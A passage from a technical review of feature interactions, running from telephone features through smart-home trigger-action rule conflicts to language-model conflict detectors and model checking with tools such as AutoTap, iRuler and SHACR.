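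The shortage of published evidence does not show that the methods failed, because companies were reluctant to discuss how they worked, and Calder and colleagues assume that some of the research did reach industry. They also credit formal methods with making the problem much clearer, because writing a precise description forced engineers to state assumptions that had been ambiguous. But after a decade of workshops, they could not point to a method that had clearly solved the problem.

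### Settling clashes during the call

Online methods handle clashes between features as they happen during a call, so designers don't have to predict every one in advance. Some use a feature manager, a program that monitors calls and controls which features may act. In others, the features exchange messages to negotiate a result.

The simplest managers use tables that engineers prepare in advance. When one feature is active, the manager looks up whether another may start. The lookup is quick, but engineers still have to compare pairs of features to fill in the tables. The method also fails when a new feature comes from a company that will not disclose how the feature works.

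To avoid that dependence, some researchers first ran each feature alone in a closed test environment and stored a record of its behaviour for the manager to use later. This works even for old equipment with no documentation, since the test can treat the whole existing system as one feature. However, the stored records grow with the number of features, and each record can include only the situations that arose during the test.

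Marples and Magill built a manager that needs no advance information. It assumes an interaction whenever more than one feature responds to the same event. It then tries out the possible results, undoes the ones it rejects, and chooses by a simple order of precedence. Maria's line is an ideal case for this method because both of her features respond to Lena's call. It is less clear that the method would catch the interaction in the teenager's case, because screening has already finished its check when forwarding begins.

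In negotiation, each feature has a program that represents its goal. These programs exchange proposals until they find one that satisfies all the goals or pass the dispute to an arbitrator. One version gives every goal a score from 0 to 100, adjusts the scores during the call, and carries out the action with the highest score. The designers still have to specify in advance which goals are incompatible. Features in older networks also had no good way to communicate, so companies would have had to change the network itself to use negotiation. Calder and colleagues found only two apparent industrial implementations of online methods, an experimental platform called Touring Machine and a product from the manufacturer Mitel. Both were based on negotiation.

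As governments opened telephone networks to competition, more features came from companies that kept the details secret, so online methods that need little information became more attractive. But the methods with the most advance information produced the best resolutions. Without that information, many systems just ended the call. The reviewers defend this as reasonable because a call is cheap and a cleverer solution might confuse people.

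### Zave and Jackson's architecture

In December 1996, Zave and the computer scientist Michael Jackson conceived Distributed Feature Composition, a design to try to control interactions by specifying how features may be combined. Each feature is one or more separate boxes, and a router links the boxes that a call needs into a chain. Voice and signals travel through the chain, and each box can pass a signal on, change it or absorb it. A box needs no information about its neighbours.

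In a design like this, the order of the boxes can resolve Maria's case without either feature's program having to mention the other. If the call-waiting box is nearer to her phone, it receives the busy signal first. It absorbs the signal and lets Lena wait, so the signal never reaches the forwarding box. If Ahmed calls while call waiting is already in use, the signal passes through to the forwarding box, which sends his call to the office.

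Zave illustrates the advantage with an example. Suppose that two features handle busy lines, the older one under condition *E*₁ and the newer one under condition *E*₂, and that the newer one should take precedence. Without a general rule for combining them, an engineer must change the older feature's condition from *E*₁ to *E*₁ ∧ ¬*E*₂, then add another exception for each further feature with higher precedence. If the system always picks the applicable feature with the highest priority, the engineer can give the new feature a priority and leave the old descriptions unchanged.

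Unlike most of the work in the review, the architecture went into real use. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, the project's own history, AT&T engineers used it to build eleven advanced features in two months for a trial of the company's first public internet telephone service, which later had 100,000 customers. The team then built AT&T's internal teleconferencing system, and a technical standard for internet telephony adopted the approach. This shows that the design was practical on a large scale, but without a comparison we can't tell how many interactions it prevented.

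Somebody still has to choose the order, and the chain has the same limits as any other fixed order. Bredereke points out that features in the original design could not build on one another in an organised way. The design's concept of a telephone number also did not distinguish between a person, the person's current role and the device in use.

That distinction matters in one of Zave's examples. Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, her calls should follow him to Carol's phone, where he is working. But if Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice is borrowing his office, Alice's calls should stop at Bob's phone. The forwarding settings are the same in both cases, but the reasons for them differ, and nobody entered those reasons into the system.

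Some conflicts would remain under any architecture, because the people involved want different things. One customer pays to see who is calling, and another pays to hide her number. When the second calls the first, somebody has to decide whose wish counts. Bredereke reports that this conflict remained in Tina, a redesign by an international consortium of telephone and computer companies, even though Tina eliminated several other kinds of interaction.

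### Interactions that people want

Trying to eliminate all interactions would be a mistake. Zave complains that most of the research treated them as bad, when some are the reason for having the features. A customer who gives call waiting priority over forwarding wants one feature to suppress the other. In another of her examples, a doctor calls a patient from home, and an identification feature shows the number of the doctor's practice instead of the home number. If the patient calls that number later, a second feature routes the call to the doctor at the hospital. The features are more useful together because the first changes the number that the second receives.

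This is technically very similar to the case where Carol's phone accepted a call from Alice. In both, one feature replaces the caller's number and so changes what another feature does. A detector that reports every replaced number would flag the doctor's call as well as Alice's, and one that ignores replaced numbers would miss both.

Zave allows that some interactions are always bad. A program can safely report a fault if combining features produces a contradiction or breaks a well-established principle of the whole system, but she says telephone systems have few such principles. In other cases, whether an interaction is good or bad is often subjective and depends on what people want the system to do. Au and Atlee conclude that a checker has two jobs, to confirm that the intended interactions work as specified and to find the ones that nobody specified. Somebody must write down which interactions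 are intended before the checker can do either job.

Home automation has the same difficulty, and later studies found people who deliberately used combinations of rules that a tool would flag.

### What carries over to other separately written rules

The telephone cases arose because features written by different authors acted on the same system, and the same is true of rules in a home. Calder and colleagues already expected the problem to spread to networked household appliances and cars. They mention a thief who hits the front of an empty parked car, which makes the safety system respond as if there had been an accident and unlock the doors to let passengers out.

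If the same language model writes one rule in March and another in October without seeing the first, the two rules are as independent as features from two companies. Showing the model the existing rules would help it avoid obvious clashes, but the three-feature case suggests that it should check all the rules together, not just compare the new one with each old one.

Setting priorities works well when two rules respond to the same event and one should take precedence. It does not help when one rule changes the meaning of a term another rule relies on. Suppose a home has an "away" setting, and one rule turns on the alarm when that setting becomes active. Months later, someone who wants lower heating at night writes a rule that switches the house to "away" at 11 pm, because "away" also turns down the heating. The alarm now turns on while the family is inside, and someone walking to the kitchen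 sets it off. Changing the order of the rules would not fix this. The house needs separate settings for "nobody is home" and "save energy", just as the telephone network needed to distinguish the number dialled from the person reached.

Recording the reason for a rule would also help. "Turn off the hall light at midnight" could be meant to save electricity or to let a child sleep. A new rule that turns the light on whenever someone walks past may fit the first purpose but not the second. The midnight rule has the same trigger and action either way, so neither a person nor a program can tell from them whether the combination is a fault. The user's request often includes the reason, and the model that drafts the rule could save it with the rule with almost no extra work.

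Telephone engineers' habit of ending the call when features clashed is a less useful precedent. It worked because a dropped call does little harm and the caller notices at once. If two rules send opposite commands to a heater on a freezing night, cancelling both could let the pipes freeze and burst. A safe response to a clash has to be chosen for each device, and sometimes for each season.

Calder and colleagues thought that technical progress would depend on who, if anyone, was responsible for making services from different companies work together. For the older features, Bellcore and the switch manufacturers at least wrote down what should happen. A home may have rules written by Google's model, the maker of the door lock and a stranger on a forum. None of the three has a list of the others' rules, so the resident who approved them has to make them work together.

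## Finding conflicts between rules

A program can compare a household's rules much faster than the resident can, if each rule is in a form it can process. Researchers usually write a rule as a triple, *R* = (*t*, *c*, *a*), where *t* is the trigger, *c* the condition and *a* the action. Bob's unlocking rule becomes (Bob arrives home, true, unlock the door). The condition is "true" because Bob set none, so the rule runs whenever he arrives.

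### Types of interaction

*Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) defines six ways rules can interfere with one another. The table gives simplified versions of these for two rules, *R*₁ and *R*₂, and adds chains and enabling.

| Interaction | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite actions | *t*₁, *c*₁, *t*₂ and *c*₂ can all hold together, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ set one device to different values | Motion unlocks the door, a timer locks it at 11 pm, and somebody walks past at 11 pm |
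| Chain | *a*₁ causes *t*₂ while *c*₂ holds | Motion unlocks the door, and the unlocked door sets off a text message |
| Loop | A chain leads from *R*₁ back to *R*₁ | The heater warms the room until a window opens, and the cold air restarts the heater |
| Revert | A chain from *R*₁ ends in an action that undoes *a*₁ | Motion turns on a light, and another rule turns off any light that comes on |
| Disabling | *a*₁ makes *c*₂ false | Motion at the door disarms the alarm, but the rule that reports motion works only while the alarm is armed |
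| Enabling | *a*₁ makes *c*₂ true | A bedtime rule sets the house to "night", which allows a night-only rule to run |
| Bypass | *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the same, but *c*₂ is easier to satisfy than *c*₁ | One rule opens the window above 30 °C only if somebody is home, and another opens it above 30 °C regardless |
| Duplication | Both rules perform the same action | Two rules each make the same payment |

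As with telephone features, any of these may be what the resident wants.

In an explicit chain, one rule's action directly triggers the next rule, as when unlocking the door turned off the security camera. In an implicit chain, one device affects another's sensor through a physical channel, such as temperature or motion. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one rule turns on the heater in response to a voice command, and another opens the windows when the temperature passes 30 °C. A burglar who can get the command to the speaker can eventually get a window open, although neither rule links voice commands to windows.

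### Testing a pair with a solver

The test for opposite actions is a question about whether several constraints can hold together, which is what an SMT solver decides. Suppose that *R*₁ sets device *d*₁ to the value *v*₁, and *R*₂ sets *d*₂ to *v*₂. The two rules can clash if this formula has a solution:

*t*₁ ∧ *c*₁ ∧ *t*₂ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ (*d*₁ = *d*₂) ∧ (*v*₁ ≠ *v*₂)

The solver first treats each comparison, such as "the temperature is above 28", as a statement that is either true or false, and looks for a combination of true and false values that makes the whole formula true. It then checks whether any numbers fit that combination. If none do, it rules the combination out and tries another.

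Take two rules for the same window:

- Cooling: IF the temperature rises above 24 °C WHILE somebody is home THEN open the window.
- Air conditioning: IF the temperature rises above 28 °C WHILE the air conditioner is on THEN close the window.

Both actions concern one window and set it to different values, so the last two parts of the formula are true. Let *T* be the temperature, *h* mean that somebody is home, and *k* that the air conditioner is on. That leaves:

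*T* > 24 ∧ *h* ∧ *T* > 28 ∧ *k*

The solver returns "satisfiable" and gives a case, such as 29 °C with somebody home and the air conditioner on. If the second rule closed the window when the temperature fell below 20 °C, the formula would contain *T* > 24 and *T* < 20, which no number satisfies. The solver would then return "unsatisfiable", which proves that the two situations never overlap. No amount of testing in a real house could prove this.

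However, this formula treats the triggers as states, when they are really events that happen only as a reading crosses the threshold. If *T*₀ is the earlier reading and *T*₁ the later one, both rules fire on the same reading only if:

*T*₀ ≤ 24 ∧ *T*₁ > 28

The temperature must therefore jump by more than four degrees between readings. A sensor that reports once an hour could record such a jump on a hot morning. If the sensor reports every half-degree change, an engineer can add the constraint *T*₁ − *T*₀ ≤ 0.5, and the formula no longer has a solution.

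The window will still open at 24 °C and close at 28 °C, which may be what the resident wants. But if the air conditioner comes on at 29 °C, the closing rule's trigger has already passed, and the air conditioner runs with the window open. Finding this fault requires searching whole sequences of events, as model checking does, rather than testing a single moment.

The solver can also return a situation that satisfies the formula but could not happen in reality, such as a four-degree jump in a second. *MANTRA* (2026), which uses a solver called Z3 to check test scenarios for AI agents, describes a similar problem. Its most obvious query was too coarse, because the solver could satisfy it without isolating the real disagreement. A more specific query produced a sequence of steps that showed the conflict.

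### How the number of combinations grows

Forty rules form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. A person who spent a minute checking each would need 13 hours for the pairs and more than 160 hours for the triples. A program that took a hundredth of a second per check would finish the pairs in about eight seconds and the triples in under two minutes. A forty-first rule adds only 40 pairs and 780 triples, so a platform could easily check these each time somebody saves a rule.

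Checking rules in pairs is enough to find opposite commands sent at the same moment, since any such clash involves two actions on one device. Larger groups matter when another rule creates the situation in which the clash or accident happens. Testing every group would be impractical, because forty rules have about 1.1 trillion subsets. A program can avoid most of that work by drawing an arrow from one rule to another only if the first rule's action could cause the second's trigger or change its condition, and then following the arrows. The difficult part is determining which rules can affect each other in these ways.

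### iRuler and the rules on IFTTT

Wang and colleagues built iRuler, a tool that follows such arrows. It first converts each rule into a trigger, a condition and an action. It then builds a model of the home from the list of devices, their rooms and the effects of each command. In this model, for example, turning on the bedroom heater sets its switch to "on" and raises the bedroom temperature step by step, without affecting the living room.

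Maude, the modelling tool that Cheng and colleagues used in *AutoIoT*, then searches the model. From each combination of device states, it looks for a sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, that leads to one of the faults. It keeps constraints such as *T* > 30 as formulas, so one path can represent every temperature above 30 °C. An SMT solver discards any path whose constraints cannot all be true together. The clock jumps between the times that appear in the rules, for instance from 8 am straight to 9 am, which further reduces the work.

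To apply the tool to real rules, the researchers collected 315,393 public rules from IFTTT in October 2018. IFTTT does not publish which actions can cause which triggers. Assuming that every action in a service can cause every trigger in that service gave 6,637 links, including absurd ones, such as locking a door raising the humidity. So the researchers trained a program to judge each link from the short descriptions on IFTTT's website. It reduced the number of links by 72% and missed about 9% of the real ones. The researchers calculated these figures partly on the program's training data, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar services.

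They also had no record of which rules real people run together, so they made up households with between 2 and 60 rules, choosing popular rules more often. They found at least one possible fault in 66% of these households. Duplication was the most common fault, and loops were frequent in households with more than 15 rules. In a separate test, they assumed that people who publish rules on IFTTT run all their own rules at once. Among people who had published at least ten rules, about one in five had a fault other than duplication.

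These figures measure how often problems are possible and probably overstate how often they occur. IFTTT hides many of the thresholds and conditions, so iRuler treated any action that might cause a trigger as if it always would. It could not distinguish a rule for 10 °C from one for 30 °C. Duplication is also often harmless, since turning off a lamp twice has the same effect as turning it off once.

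Some of the combinations would clearly cause trouble, though. One rule phoned the user whenever an appointment appeared in her calendar, and another added an appointment whenever she missed a call. If she let a call go to voicemail, the calls and appointments would continue indefinitely. Another user had a rule that armed an alarm at 10 am and kept it armed until the user's phone joined the home Wi-Fi, and a second rule that switched off the Wi-Fi at 9:55. The first rule would then arm the alarm with the user inside. The longest loop ran through nine rules in a set of thirty, and few people would find it by reading the rules.

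About 65% of the IFTTT rules had an action that could directly trigger another rule, but only 3% could do so through a physical channel, perhaps because many of the rules connect online services. Physical effects matter more in smart-home apps. Trimananda, Aqajari and colleagues studied 267 of these apps and found conflicts in nearly 60% of the pairs that used the same device and in more than 90% of the pairs that interacted physically. The share among all pairs would be lower, because these pairs already had something in common. Their model-checking tool detected up to 96% of the conflicts.

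A tool can also make mistakes before it starts comparing rules. If it misreads an app's rule, even a perfect solver will check the wrong rule. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes HomeGuard, which extracts rules from the code of SmartThings apps. It analysed 124 of 146 apps correctly. The researchers then compared 90 apps and found that many could interfere with one another, especially those that controlled a commonly used switch or the home's mode.

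### The vacuum cleaner that unlocks the door

Even correctly extracted rules may omit the fact that connects them. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe a flat with three rules:

- The robot vacuum cleans the flat on a schedule.
- IF the hallway sensor detects motion THEN record that somebody is present.
- IF the flat records somebody as present WHILE it is daytime THEN unlock the front door.

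One day, the vacuum drives through the hallway while everyone is out. The sensor detects it, the presence rule records a person in the flat, and the door unlocks. A program that compares the rules' text can link the presence rule to the unlocking rule because both mention the presence record. It would not link the vacuum rule to the presence rule, because neither mentions the other's device. The test for opposite actions also finds no conflict in any of the three pairs, because each rule controls a different thing.

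SHACR adds the missing connection using a knowledge graph, a network of rooms, devices, sensor readings and rules. An arrow labelled "affects" runs from the vacuum's cleaning function to the motion reading, completing the path from the cleaning schedule to the unlocked door. The same kind of arrow can show that a smart plug powers a security camera, so a rule that turns off the plug at night also turns off the camera.

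Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, reads the part of the graph for one flat and looks for conflicts. An earlier design used a fixed database query, which found only opposite commands to the same device, so the researchers had the model detect conflicts instead. They tested SHACR on 203 rules in 70 simulated flats, where 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict.

Their main score, F1, combines two measures. Precision *P* is the share of flagged rules that really are in a conflict, and recall *Q* is the share of conflicting rules that the system flags:

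F1 = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*)

A system scores 1 if it finds every conflicting rule without a false alarm. If either measure is low, F1 is low too.

| System | Conflicting rules found, of 88 | False alarms, of 115 harmless rules | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISCR, an older checker without a language model | 33 | 14 | 0.49 |
| IoTC², an older checker without a language model | 38 | 14 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the rule text only | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
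| The same model with the graph | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| With the graph and three examples of conflicts | 79 | 20 | 0.84 |
| With the graph, the same examples and four harmless cases | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

The rise from 0.59 to 0.79 is good evidence that the graph helps, because the model stayed the same. With the graph, it found 28 more conflicting rules and raised six more false alarms. Without the graph, the seven examples raised the score only to 0.66. The model could learn from an example that a physical link matters, but it still had no way to check whether a particular flat contained one.

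The score of 0.95 is harder to trust because the researchers chose the four harmless examples to match the kinds of false alarm that SHACR had raised on these flats. They acknowledge that perfect precision is probably optimistic for real homes. A fairer test would use the seven examples on rules that nobody had looked at when choosing the examples.

Before it was given any examples, SHACR found 89% of the direct contradictions and 77% of the conflicts that ran through longer chains of devices, but only 52% of those that ran through a quantity such as temperature or smoke. For these, the model had to judge both whether a physical side effect was possible and whether it was unwanted.

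The comparison with the older checkers also makes rule text look less useful than it is. One of their false alarms concerned a plant light that turns on below 200 lux and off above 800 lux. An SMT solver could have ruled out a conflict from the thresholds in the rules, because no light level is both below 200 and above 800 lux. A solver would not have cleared every false alarm. When one rule unlocks a door because of smoke and another keeps it locked, the commands are opposite, but the smoke rule is meant to override the other. The original checkers might also have done better than the versions tested, which the researchers rebuilt from published descriptions.

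### Who supplies the graph

SHACR fills in its "affects" arrows from device documentation and the text of the rules. These sources cover general facts, such as that heaters warm rooms, but not the details of a particular home, such as which plug powers the hallway camera or whether the vacuum's route passes the motion sensor. The researchers had a full specification of every simulated flat in their experiment, but in a real flat the resident or an installer has to supply these details and update them whenever somebody moves a device. iRuler also requires the user to list the devices and their locations.

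A missing arrow is more dangerous than an extra one. An extra arrow may cause a false alarm, which the resident can dismiss. But if the arrow from the vacuum to the sensor is missing, the report on the flat shows no conflict even though there is one.

The check that follows a repair has a similar gap. SHACR proposes a change to a rule, waits for the user to approve it, and then tests the two rules again, but only for opposite commands to a shared device. This test cannot confirm that a repair has stopped the vacuum from unlocking the door, because that case does not involve opposite commands.

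A language model could help draft the arrows. It is common knowledge that a vacuum can set off a motion sensor, so the model could ask the resident whether their vacuum passes through the hallway. Most people would find that much easier to answer than whether three rules are safe together.

### Language models as conflict detectors

Asking a model to read the rules and report any conflicts takes far less effort than building a formal checker. Quantrill, Khajehnouri and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Cracking IoT Security* (January 2026), using rules from openHAB, another free home-automation system. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and two of Meta's Llama models, the smaller of which was Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model zero, one or two examples and checked its answers against a list of interactions validated by hand. They then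 repeated the test with altered versions of the rules to see whether the models depended on the rules being in a familiar form.

The models showed some promise on interactions that involved actions and conditions. Their accuracy fell significantly when they had to trace a structure across several rules, especially in the altered versions. Accuracy also varied widely with the type of interaction and the prompt, and no model was consistently reliable. Static analysis, which examines rules by fixed procedures without running them, gave stable results on both sets. Quantrill and colleagues suggest using static analysis to trace the structure and a model to help filter out false alarms.

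The five models that SHACR and this test used are all well behind current ones, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Newer models have largely solved the simplest version of the task. *Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 500 sets of requirements for computer networks, asking whether each set contained a contradiction. In a typical contradiction, one sentence let Geneva reach a range of addresses and another forbade it. GPT-5.5 got all 500 right, while the best of seven small models got 84%.

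Masood and Nofal also wrote a 43-line program that extracts each place and address range and reports a conflict if the requirements both allow and forbid the connection. The program can prove that a conflict exists, but it may miss one in a sentence that it fails to interpret. The program and the seven small models, with GPT-5.5 handling the 16% of cases that remained uncertain, together reached 98.6%.

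In a large collection of rules, a model must find the two that conflict before it can compare them. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, measured how much harder this makes the task, using the written policies of an American police department, which have nearly 20,000 sections. Their more thorough system identified 23 of 26 conflicts when shown the right section alongside a short list of requirements, but 16 when it had to search two whole documents. They estimated that a cheaper system, which looked for sections with similar content, would find about 42%. Similarity is a poor guide because conflicting rules may share few words. One policy prohibited narcotics officers from ever wearing a uniform off duty, and another required a uniform for extra-duty jobs, but neither was among the 20 sections most similar to the other.

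*CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve the search. It defines a contradiction much as the solver test does, as a pair of clauses that both apply to some situation in which no course of action satisfies both. One of its collections had 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs. For each clause, a model writes an imaginary clause that contradicts it, and the system looks for real clauses similar to either the original or the imaginary one. A small model screens the candidates, and a final check examines each remaining pair with the five clauses before and after it, in case a neighbouring clause contains an exception.

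This method had F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.92 on three collections. In matched comparisons, the scores were at most 0.34 when a model was given whole documents at once or when an older type of text classifier was used. The researchers had written many of the contradictions themselves, which may have made them easier to find than natural ones. But the system also found five genuine contradictions in the existing policies of a university and a US federal agency.

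A home with forty rules mostly avoids this search problem, because a model can examine all 780 pairs one at a time. Using more than one model would still help. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared detectors on ten privacy policies. Two traditional tools found no true contradictions. Every combination of model and prompt did better, but no combination found them all. These findings are compatible with the stable results of static analysis on openHAB, because that analysis used a different tool and worked on home rules, which already have a formal structure, rather than on ordinary prose.

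Current models can also miss a conflict when given both rules. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 twelve rules for writing programs. One rule required a function to preserve the type of number it received, so that a fraction would remain a fraction. Another required an error message for invalid input, including values of the wrong type. With the first rule alone, both models wrote a function that correctly turned 3.5 into 29.75. With all twelve rules, both wrote a function that rejected 3.5 because it was not a whole number.

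Mitsui then presented the number rule as a new addition and asked both models which existing rules conflicted with it. Neither model named the rule about invalid input in any of its five attempts. When Mitsui wrote new rules that directly opposed the existing ones, one model identified 9 of 11 conflicts and the other identified 5. The hidden conflict is a single case, so it gives no general failure rate. As with the house in which "away" meant both an empty home and lower heating, each rule was reasonable, and the trouble came from what the models took "wrong type" to mean. Running the function on 3.5 exposed the conflict immediately by producing an error instead of 29.75.

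## Model checking a set of rules

Comparing rules shows which ones could affect each other, but many faults depend on the order of events. For example, a window left open in the afternoon does no harm until it rains that night. Model checking searches such sequences automatically. *Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) describes it as a systematic check of whether a formal property holds in a model with a finite number of states. Clarke recalls in *Model Checking* that he and his students Emerson and Sistla proposed the technique in the early 1980s, and that Queille and Sifakis independently developed a similar one in Grenoble at about the same time. Engineers have since used it on computer hardware and communication protocols.

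### Rain, a window and four states

A model checker works on a transition system, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Each state has labels for the facts that are true in it, such as "raining" or "closed". Zhang and colleagues illustrate AutoTap, their program for writing and repairing rules, with a home that contains only a rain sensor and a window. This home has four states, and two things can happen in each of them:

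| Current state | If the weather changes | If the window moves |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, window closed | Raining, closed | Dry, open |
| Dry, window open | **Raining, open** | Dry, closed |
| Raining, window closed | Dry, closed | **Raining, open** |
| **Raining, window open** | Dry, open | Raining, closed |

The state in bold is the one the resident wants to avoid. To express that wish, an engineer can use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes endless sequences of states. If *p* and *q* are facts about a state, the main operators are:

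- G *p* ("always"): *p* is true now and in every later state.
- F *p* ("eventually"): *p* is true now or in some later state.
- X *p* ("next"): *p* is true in the next state.
- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* becomes true at some point, and *p* stays true until then.

The property for the window is G(raining → closed). The part in brackets is false only when it is raining and the window is open, so the formula forbids one of the four states. The home satisfies the property if no sequence of events in the model reaches that state.

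### Searching for a counterexample

Suppose the home starts dry with the window closed, and has no rules. A simple checker lists every state that one event can lead to, then every state that a second event can lead to, and so on. After two events it reaches the forbidden state and reports the route as a counterexample:

1. It is dry and the window is closed.
2. The window opens.
3. It begins to rain.

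The obvious repair is the rule IF it begins to rain THEN close the window. The window is still open for an instant after the rain begins, which violates the property if we read it strictly. AutoTap ignores this state as transient because the rule immediately closes the window. The model has no clock, so it doesn't account for the seconds a real window takes to close.

When the checker runs again with the new rule, it finds another counterexample:

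1. It is dry and the window is closed.
2. It begins to rain.
3. The window opens.

The rule fired at step 2, when the window was already closed, and it will not fire again until the next shower. Two events can lead to the forbidden state, and the obvious rule handles only one of them. The home also needs the rule IF the window opens WHILE it is raining THEN close the window.

With both rules in place, the checker finds only three states in which the home can remain. It stops searching when no event leads to a new state. Those three states cover behaviours of any length, since a window that opens and closes for ten years only moves the home among them. The checker treats rare and common events alike, which Katoen lists as an advantage over testing. A month's trial would probably miss a condition that arises once a year, but a full search will find it if the model contains it.

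The result still depends on where the search starts. If the resident switches on the two rules during a storm, with the window already open, neither rule fires, because the rain began and the window opened before the rules were on. Starting the search from all four states, rather than only from a dry house with a closed window, would reveal this.

### How AutoTap writes the missing rules

A checker reports a fault but does not repair it. AutoTap works out the rules from the model rather than guessing a rule, checking it, and guessing again if the check fails, because even a small home allows a huge number of possible rules.

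The model checker first builds a diagram of all the behaviours that break the property. The diagram is a Büchi automaton, a machine that classifies endless sequences and accepts those that visit marked nodes infinitely often. The rain property needs only two nodes, "no violation so far" and "violated", and the second is marked. A sequence moves to "violated" when it is raining with the window open, and it stays there for ever because closing the window later does not undo the violation.

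AutoTap combines these two nodes with the four states of the home. Before any violation, the home can be in any of the three permitted states. After a violation, it can be in any of the four. AutoTap then looks for the events that lead from the part without a violation to the part with one, which Zhang and colleagues call bridge edges. There are two here:

- It begins to rain while the window is open.
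- The window opens while it is raining.

To cut a bridge, AutoTap usually adds a rule. The rule's trigger is the event on the bridge, its condition is the state just before that event, and its action leads out of the forbidden state. For the first bridge, this gives IF it begins to rain WHILE it is dry and the window is open THEN close the window. The end of the rain would also lead out of the forbidden state, but no device can stop the rain, so AutoTap rules out that action. It can drop "it is dry" from the condition, since rain can only begin when it is dry. It keeps "the window is open" so that the rule does not fire when there is nothing to close.

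AutoTap avoids rules that reverse their own trigger when there is an alternative, but for the other bridge, the only available action is to close the window that has just opened.

If an existing rule causes the event on a bridge, AutoTap narrows that rule instead of adding another. Suppose a cooling rule opens the window when the temperature rises above 24 °C. On a warm, wet day, an additional rule would close the window as soon as the cooling rule opened it. It is better to add the condition "WHILE it is not raining" to the cooling rule. This repair satisfies the rain property, but it can leave the house warm. If the temperature passes 24 °C during a shower and stays above it, the window remains closed after the rain stops, because the rule triggers only when the temperature rises past 24 °C. AutoTap would not prevent this unless the resident had also written a property about cooling.

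### Compliant and accommodating repairs

Zhang and colleagues call a repair compliant if no behaviour can still break the property, and accommodating if it preserves every behaviour that already satisfied the property. Adding only one of the two rain rules would be accommodating, but some behaviour could still break the property. Keeping the window shut all year would be compliant but not accommodating, because the resident could no longer open it on a sunny day.

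Cutting all the bridges removes exactly the behaviours that break the property, because each of these has to cross a bridge and no behaviour that satisfies the property ever does.

This reasoning works only for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Once a safety property has been broken, nothing that happens later can repair it, so there is always a particular event that causes the violation. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. *An introduction to model checking* gives the example of a lift that must eventually answer every call. In a home, a resident might want the window to open eventually whenever the air becomes stuffy:

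G(stuffy → F open)

A window that has stayed shut for a week could still open on the eighth day, so no single event shows that the property "the window eventually opens" has failed. AutoTap would therefore have no bridge transition to remove.

Adding a deadline solves this. "The window opens within ten minutes of the air becoming stuffy" is a safety property, because the violation is final if ten minutes pass without the window opening. AutoTap handles deadlines by adding countdown timers to the model. As in iRuler, the clock jumps to the next timer's expiry, so if two timers have 30 and 100 seconds left, a single step takes them to 0 and 70. The restriction to safety properties may also matter little in practice, since the common wishes that Zhang and colleagues collected from smart-home users were all safety properties.

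### How well the repairs worked

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoTap on 158 sets of properties that participants in a user study had written correctly. AutoTap produced suitable rules for 157. The exception required the oven door to be both closed and locked whenever someone called Bobbie was in the kitchen. If Bobbie walks in while the door is open, the system has to close and lock it, but AutoTap considers only one action for each bridge.

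The 158 sets described at most 14 household tasks, so the 157 successes are less varied than their number suggests. They do show that the method can handle different people's ways of expressing the same wish. AutoTap found about two possible programs per set on average, all of which satisfied the properties. The most it found was 27, for a task that needed three rules, each of which could open any one of three windows.

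The researchers also made 25 faulty programs by introducing random faults into ten correct ones. AutoTap repaired 23 so that they satisfied the property again, but only 13 of these repairs undid the researchers' changes. The other ten satisfied the property in a different way, which might not suit the person who wrote the original rules.

Both failures involved a rule that triggered itself. In one, the thermostat was never supposed to go above 80 °F, but a faulty rule set it to 81 °F whenever it passed 80. AutoTap ignores states that a rule immediately changes. Because this rule kept triggering itself, AutoTap treated each state as temporary and did not detect the violation.

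A resident may want several properties at once. AutoTap joins them with "and" and looks for rules that satisfy the whole formula. For each of the seven combinations that Zhang and colleagues tried, it either produced rules or reported that the properties conflicted. When properties conflict, AutoTap does not choose which should take priority.

### State explosion

The window model is tiny, but each added on/off device doubles the number of states, because every existing state can occur with the device on or off. Ten such devices give 1,024 states, which Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, calls easy for a modern checker. Twenty give just over a million, which is still manageable, but forty give about 1.1 trillion. Numeric variables increase the count much faster. Tripakis calculates that a program with three 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁹⁶ states, more than 10²⁸.

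Computer scientists call this state explosion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check the plans of AI agents, still lists it as a common limitation of model checking. Some checkers reduce the problem by using formulas to represent many states at once. Another remedy is to leave out whatever cannot affect the property being checked.

AutoTap starts with the devices named in the property, here the rain sensor and the window. It then finds the rules that act on either of them, adds the devices in those rules' triggers and conditions, and repeats this until there are no more devices to add. If the only other relevant rule opens the window when the temperature passes 24 °C while somebody is home, AutoTap adds the thermometer and the presence sensor. The model then has four yes-or-no variables: whether it is raining, whether the window is open, whether it is warmer than 24 °C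 and whether anyone is home. That makes 16 states, even if the house has twenty devices.

This selection follows only connections that appear in rules, so it would leave out a smart plug that powers the window's motor if no rule mentions both.

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) reduces the number of values in the model. One SmartThings app in the study controls a thermostat with 45 possible settings and reads a power meter with 100 possible levels, which would give 4,500 states. But the app only sets the thermostat to 68 °F, so Soteria models the thermostat with just two states, one for 68 °F and one for every other setting.

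In *IoTSan*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2018) divided the apps into groups whose members could affect one another and checked each group separately. This made the problem 3.4 times smaller on average. They also simplified the order of events by assuming that the apps finish responding to one outside event, such as a person leaving, before the next one occurs.

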